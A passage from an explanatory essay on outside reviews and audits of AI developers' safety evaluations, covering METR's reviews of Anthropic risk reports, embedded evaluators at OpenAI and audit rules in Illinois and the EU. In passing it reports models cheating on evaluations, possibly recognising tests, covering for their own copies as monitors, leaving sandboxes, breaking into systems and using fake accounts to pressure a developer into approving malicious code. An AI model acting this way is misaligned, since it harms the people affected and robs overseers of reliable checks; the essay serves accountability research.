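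A developer that wants a model to report on an evaluation should therefore ask for specific facts in neutral language. "List every session that ended early and how the software counted it" gives the model less room to choose what to include than "Summarise how the test went". Code can produce some of these facts, including the number of crashed sessions and the failure rate with and without them. The model can then draft the explanation using figures it did not choose.

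## Outside reviews and audits of developers' safety evaluations

A developer that removed every model from its evaluation pipeline would still have a commercial conflict of interest, because its employees would choose the scenarios and decide which sessions counted as failures. After seeing a 9% failure rate in the furniture test, they could decide that anything under 10% was acceptable.

Anthropic's staff survey about Opus 4.6 shows that a result can be open to doubt even when no model produced it. The company asked 16 employees whether the model could, with better tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none believed it could. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that three employees had initially called this likely and two had thought it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed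 up with them.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to follow up with the five staff who had said yes, since they could have misread the question. But if it questioned only those five, the number of yes answers could only fall. METR couldn't tell how much pressure they had felt. It also doubted that a small staff survey would reliably detect worrying new abilities. Anthropic's system card included the original answers, so any careful reader could have made the same objection, but METR could also question the company directly.

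### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first review was the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's February 2026 review covered the risk that Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later disaster.

For that review, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full report, including five passages it withheld from the public. The team also read a draft of an internal critique, asked more than two dozen questions, and had a shared Slack channel for discussion. The team started on 11 February and sent its review to Anthropic for clearance three weeks later.

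METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", partly because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A developer can't have such evidence before releasing a model, so METR's agreement in March is weaker support for the original decision than it seems.

One of Anthropic's main claims was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous aims from the company's tests. METR was uncertain about this, partly because the model might recognise the tests and partly because METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. In its own measurements of the models' abilities, METR caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, though it used different software and checks for the two models.

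Anthropic had also tested whether Opus 4.6 would protect its own copies by making it a monitor and giving it chances to overlook misconduct by another instance of itself. A few small trials, graded mostly by Opus 4.5, found nothing concerning. METR objected that such trials are not very informative unless Anthropic also studies how often the model recognises them as artificial and how that changes its behaviour. A model that wanted to protect its copies would have good reason to report their misconduct when a situation looked like a test.

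METR recommended using several different models for important checks, such as searching for training tasks that reward power-seeking. Ideally, people would then verify the models' judgements. This would reduce the risk that models collude or that a single model misses something important. But outside reviewers can overlook a conflict of interest even when the developer has published it. For example, METR did not mention in its list of disagreements that Opus 4.6 had debugged the software that tested it.

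The private evidence eased some of METR's concerns and raised others. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed, but it told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. METR also learned that an automated scan of training tasks had failed on 4% of them, but was largely reassured to hear that people had checked that these tasks did not look worse than the others.

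Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. The exchange improved the report, but only METR and Anthropic could see all the information that settled the objections.

METR was more critical of a separate Anthropic report on whether Opus 4.6 or weaker models could cause a catastrophe by automating research. The updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that this risk was very low.

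The October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues had a narrower basis, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and called its own review "relatively lightweight". METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low in July, as Anthropic maintained. But it attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training, so the reassurance will not last as models improve. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

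Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of the report. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In February, by contrast, METR had found that the withheld passages made little difference to its conclusions. A reader who assumed from the February finding that Anthropic's redactions were always harmless would have overestimated its monitoring in October.

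By November, METR had much more access. The table compares the three reviews.

| METR's review | Evidence available to METR | Anthropic's control over publication | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026, sabotage | Full report, an internal critique, answers to questions | Veto and redaction | Risk very low, but several supporting claims weak |
| October 2026, misalignment | Internal risk report only | Veto and redaction, neither of them used | Risk probably low, mainly because the models had limited abilities |
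| November 2026, automated research | Private report and extensive internal data | Redaction, which METR could disclose | Risk low, but the models may have crossed a warning threshold |

The last row refers to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), part of a wider study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In that study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know that some evidence is missing.

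METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement where another expert would be most likely to disagree with it.

### What incidents found by outsiders reveal

Anthropic acknowledged in its September 2026 system card that external evaluators, not its internal evaluations, had caught recent incidents. This shows that the internal tests have gaps, but not how large the gaps are, because outsiders usually test a model after the developer has tried to fix the problems it knows about. Even if the internal tests were excellent, outsiders would find only the problems those tests had missed.

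Suppose outside testers find ten kinds of misconduct in a model, and the developer's own tests had already found four of them. That would suggest the internal tests catch about 40% of the kinds of misconduct that outsiders can find. If the developer announces only the other six, nobody can make this calculation. The developer would need to record its internal findings, including any problems it has already fixed, before it sees the outsiders' results.

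Some behaviour is also too rare for a small test to detect reliably. If a model leaves its sandbox once in 5,000 trials, a developer that runs 1,000 suitable trials has an 82% chance of missing it. A partner that runs many thousands of trials will probably find it, even with no better method. The developer could correct this weakness by running more trials itself, but not by replacing the judge model.

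Outsiders can also test under conditions that the developer has not tried. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test in which the AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 real internet access, and the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. An audit like Anthropic's, where an investigator model invents the surroundings, has no real software developer to pressure. Anthropic notes that the institute has since stopped enabling internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests. This is safer for the public but may make this kind of behaviour harder to find.

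Anthropic and the institute later published separate analyses of the incident. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, XenoSpectrum reports, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models might have been trained better, or they might have recognised that they were being tested. If they recognised the test, the improvement could disappear in real use. Without the institute's analysis, the public would have had only Anthropic's interpretation.

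Outside testers make mistakes too. Anthropic reports that the same partner built all the tests in which Claude models broke into real systems, so one outsider's faulty set-up was behind all four incidents. But having to hand over records to another outsider, METR, led Anthropic to find the fourth incident before METR had examined anything.

### Who chooses the outsiders, pays them and controls what they publish

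In Murrie and Boccaccini's experiment, forensic experts' scores shifted toward the side they thought had hired them, so it matters who chooses a developer's reviewers. In most reviews of AI companies, the company picks its own reviewer. Anthropic chose METR, and OpenAI also chose its assessors. Government institutes are a partial exception because a government appoints and funds their staff. They may still need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release.

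Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Under the company's criteria for independence, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a business partnership to help companies adopt Claude, so Accenture has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company whose models it evaluates. In a custody case, an evaluator's comparable tie to one parent would raise the question of a multiple relationship.

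It is harder to establish whether reviewers were paid than what access they had. METR has said in the past that it does not take money from AI companies for evaluations, though it has accepted free use of models and computing credits. Its February review describes the process in detail but does not mention any payment.

The terms of that review let Anthropic veto publication, and METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. The October announcement brought that change. Six METR evaluators now work at Anthropic and can publish their conclusions without a veto (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), though Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). METR's November assessment shows how much a company can remove under such terms.

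OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of all four choices but argues the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this.

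OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee told Apollo that the target model had rewritten its own test software and OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could report only that the company had declined and how that limited its conclusions. Custody evaluators have a similar duty to explain gaps in their evidence.

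Another of OpenAI's assessors, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work and cites a report that Goodfire turned down a possible acquisition by OpenAI for more than $5 billion. The refusal is a sign of independence, but an assessor has an unusual reason to be agreeable if the company it assesses might one day buy it.

An evaluator can be too close to a developer even when the developer doesn't pay it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not meet the independence rules for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

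METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that METR hasn't been captured, since a captured reviewer would be unlikely to call a client's report far from adequate. But nobody knows what a reviewer without METR's ties to Anthropic would have written. A close friendship with someone whose work is under review would probably be a problem under the psychologists' test for a multiple relationship. METR could assign staff who have no such friendships, but the threat of losing access would remain, and only a rule that Anthropic doesn't control could remove it.

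Outside reviewers may also use the tested developer's models. METR did not disclose in its February review which models, if any, it used to find the runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated. METR's staff can use Anthropic's internal AI tools at the company's offices. If an evaluator asked Claude to search thousands of internal messages for evidence against Claude, the result would again depend on whether Claude could find that evidence and would report it. The evaluator could repeat some searches by keyword or with another developer's model, and should either way publish which models it used.

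### Laws and agreements on outside audits

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits will take place every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Comparable laws in California and New York do not require independent audits.

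The audit covers compliance with the law, which mainly requires a developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, but does not have to judge whether the models are safe. A developer could therefore pass the audit while following a plan that allowed the target model to grade its own sessions.

The earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Senate passed does not define "independent". However, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the results. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. It must list its staff and their conflicts of interest, describe its methods, and have its lead auditor sign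 the report. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

These conditions resemble the forensic guidelines' advice against contingent fees, but the developer would still choose and pay the auditor. An auditor who hopes to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed. The Gujarat trial used random assignment, central payment and rechecks to counter this, but the Illinois text includes none of them.

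The audit provisions in that text also don't mention use of the tested model by the developer or the auditor. The requirement to disclose conflicts applies to "personnel", which is very unlikely to cover a model. An auditor that used Claude to audit Anthropic might reveal this when describing its methods, depending on how much detail it gave.

In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic says it includes a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI says its agreements with the four outside assessors fulfil its commitments under the accord. The wording of the pledge does not specify how independent the auditors must be or whether they can use the model they are auditing as a judge.

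Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, signatories should have independent external evaluators test their most powerful models, in addition to doing their own testing. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Evaluators should get "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't explain what this means in practice. A company could argue that a few weeks of ordinary use of the finished model was appropriate, while an evaluator might want the test software, the transcripts and earlier versions. The terms on outside evaluation also don't address which model may grade the results.

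### The case against heavy requirements

Every outsider with access to a developer's systems is another person a thief or foreign government could target. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses.

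The risk depends on what outsiders take away. Anthropic has METR's staff work in its offices on company equipment, and the Illinois text lets a developer require on-site review and restrict copying and note-taking. Many useful checks need little secret material. An outside grader can measure a judge model's errors using a random sample of transcripts and the marking criteria, without the model's weights. Some transcripts contain internal code, but the developer could keep those on its own machines.

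There may also be too few people able to do these audits. NetChoice (2026), a trade group for technology companies, opposed the Illinois bill because it would expose companies to penalties of up to $3 million when there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for such audits. Auditors without a reliable method could approve a dangerous model or reject a safe one. Independence doesn't prevent such errors, as the custody evaluators who relied on invalid tests show.

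Some supporters of outside scrutiny share part of this concern. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Unlike NetChoice, Cotra, who works at METR, concludes that outsiders should investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can check their reasoning and recognise evaluators who are too friendly to companies. Anthropic's redactions in November made it much harder for METR to meet that standard.

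NetChoice's objection is stronger against an audit that certifies a model as safe than against one that checks specific facts. An auditor needs no new science to establish which model graded a test, whether the target changed the software, and whether people read a random sample of the passed transcripts. Illinois has also given auditors until 2028 to develop their methods. Waiting for mature standards before allowing audits could delay the standards too, because people develop auditing methods partly by doing audits.

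Of the objections to outside reviews, delay affects developers most directly. METR's February review took about three weeks, even though it mostly used existing evidence. A developer that had to wait for such a review before each release would lose that time to its competitors, and might respond by giving outsiders less to examine. But a review that comes too late loses much of its value. METR's October review covered models from July, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 in the meantime. An annual audit would be slower still. Anthropic published at least nine system cards between February and November 2026, so a yearly auditor would have to concentrate on the company's procedures rather than each release.

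Placing evaluators inside the company during training could shorten the wait and reveal more, since they would know the tests and the staff before the final model was ready. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because they arose much earlier in development. Apollo is one of OpenAI's embedded assessors and gains work from such arrangements, but its point about timing is still correct. An outsider who arrives for the last three weeks can't observe what the target model did two months earlier, such as repairing its own test software.

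However, working inside a company for months may make evaluators more sympathetic to it. Regular rotation of staff would help, but it would remove people who have learned how the company works. Outside evaluators can also give a company credibility that it hasn't earned. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if developers give their findings little weight. A developer could address the last problem by committing in advance to delay a release if the evaluators report a particular result, such as a judge model missing more than a stated share of planted violations.
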